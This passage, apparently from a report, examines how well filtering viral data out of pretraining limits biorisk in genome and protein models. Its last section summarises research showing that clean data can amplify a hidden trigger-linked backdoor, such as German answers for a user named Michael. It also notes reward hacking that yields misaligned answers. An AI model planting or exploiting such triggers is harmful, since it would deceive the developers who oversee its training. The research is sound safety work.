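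More detailed tests gave less clear results. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter version's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.034. Fine-tuning on viral sequences raised it to 0.164, about the same as for ESM-2, a protein model whose makers had not filtered out these viruses.

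The researchers also fitted a linear probe to Evo 2's activations, using 5,600 measured mutations and without fine-tuning the model. The probe's correlation was 0.159, and they conclude that the model's representations already contained relevant knowledge despite the filter.

As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genomes. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher than Llama's, so Llama's must have been about 0.10. This suggests a more modest conclusion, since nearly two-thirds of the probe's correlation was available without any training on DNA. The rest may reflect what Evo 2 learned from permitted organisms. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest overall and say that their findings do not show a real-world threat.

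Another of their experiments measured how far learning spreads between related viruses. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of viruses while holding out one species or one genus, the next larger grouping. When they held out a species, the model's perplexity on that species fell within 50 steps to its level on DNA from the original training data. But when they held out a genus, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by only about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps did not significantly improve it in another.

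A filter that missed some species in a genus would therefore probably let the model learn about the others too. The model would learn much less about species in other genera. These conclusions are about sequence prediction, and useful knowledge about a virus may spread differently.

### Protein models with and without viruses

There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests can't show how much ability the filter removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models based on ESM-2 that were trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Viral proteins made up 0.9% of the sequences, and removing them all hardly affected predictions for other proteins.

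Filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with measured mutation effects rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones, so data from other organisms was enough to produce about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and is based on one training run per model.

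Fine-tuning on permitted data could also restore some of the lost ability. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on data filtered to remove both viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of measurements, the same fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and stayed well ahead.

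The effect of filtering spread much less from one family of viruses to another. A 650-million-parameter model trained without some families got worse mainly at those families and changed little on the rest. The remaining families did not make up for the missing ones, which helps a developer who removes every family of concern. But filtering some families gave almost no protection against the others, so the model would still learn about a family that nobody labeled.

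The effect was also uneven when the labels were exact. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, the average correlation on viral mutations fell by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences best, so performance there could fall the most.

### Clean examples that strengthen bad ones

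Permitted data can also change what a model learns from the bad examples that a filter misses. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that clean examples can strengthen the effect of the bad ones rather than dilute it.

In the main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect.

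Three other experiments had similar results. In each, the bad examples shared a trigger that the clean ones lacked. The last two columns show how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Bad examples | Trait | Bad examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names for "Michael" | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
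| Reward hacking under a special prompt | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, mislabeled as 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Every bad example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so it's impossible to tell from the bad data alone which of them goes with the trait. Training that keeps weights small then ties the trait mostly to the task.

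Suppose the task feature has size 1 and the trigger has size 0.3. The smallest weights that fit the bad examples attribute 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 92%, of the trait to the task and 8% to the trigger. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains only the trigger, so the trait hardly appears. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so fitting them forces the task's weight toward zero, and the trigger must account for the whole trait.

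A filter that catches most bad examples can still prevent most of the effect. When Clarke and colleagues cut the number of outdated bird names from 600 to 100 in an experiment with another model, Gemma 3 4B, the trait appeared in 7.7% of answers instead of 77.3%. Unrelated clean data did not produce the trait, and neither did the German lists once the researchers had removed Michael's name.

Examples missed at random usually share no trigger. A labeler with a blind spot is more likely to miss examples that do share one, such as an unusual format that few harmless documents use. A developer who trains a test model on those examples alone might see no effect and wrongly conclude that they are safe to mix with the rest of the data.
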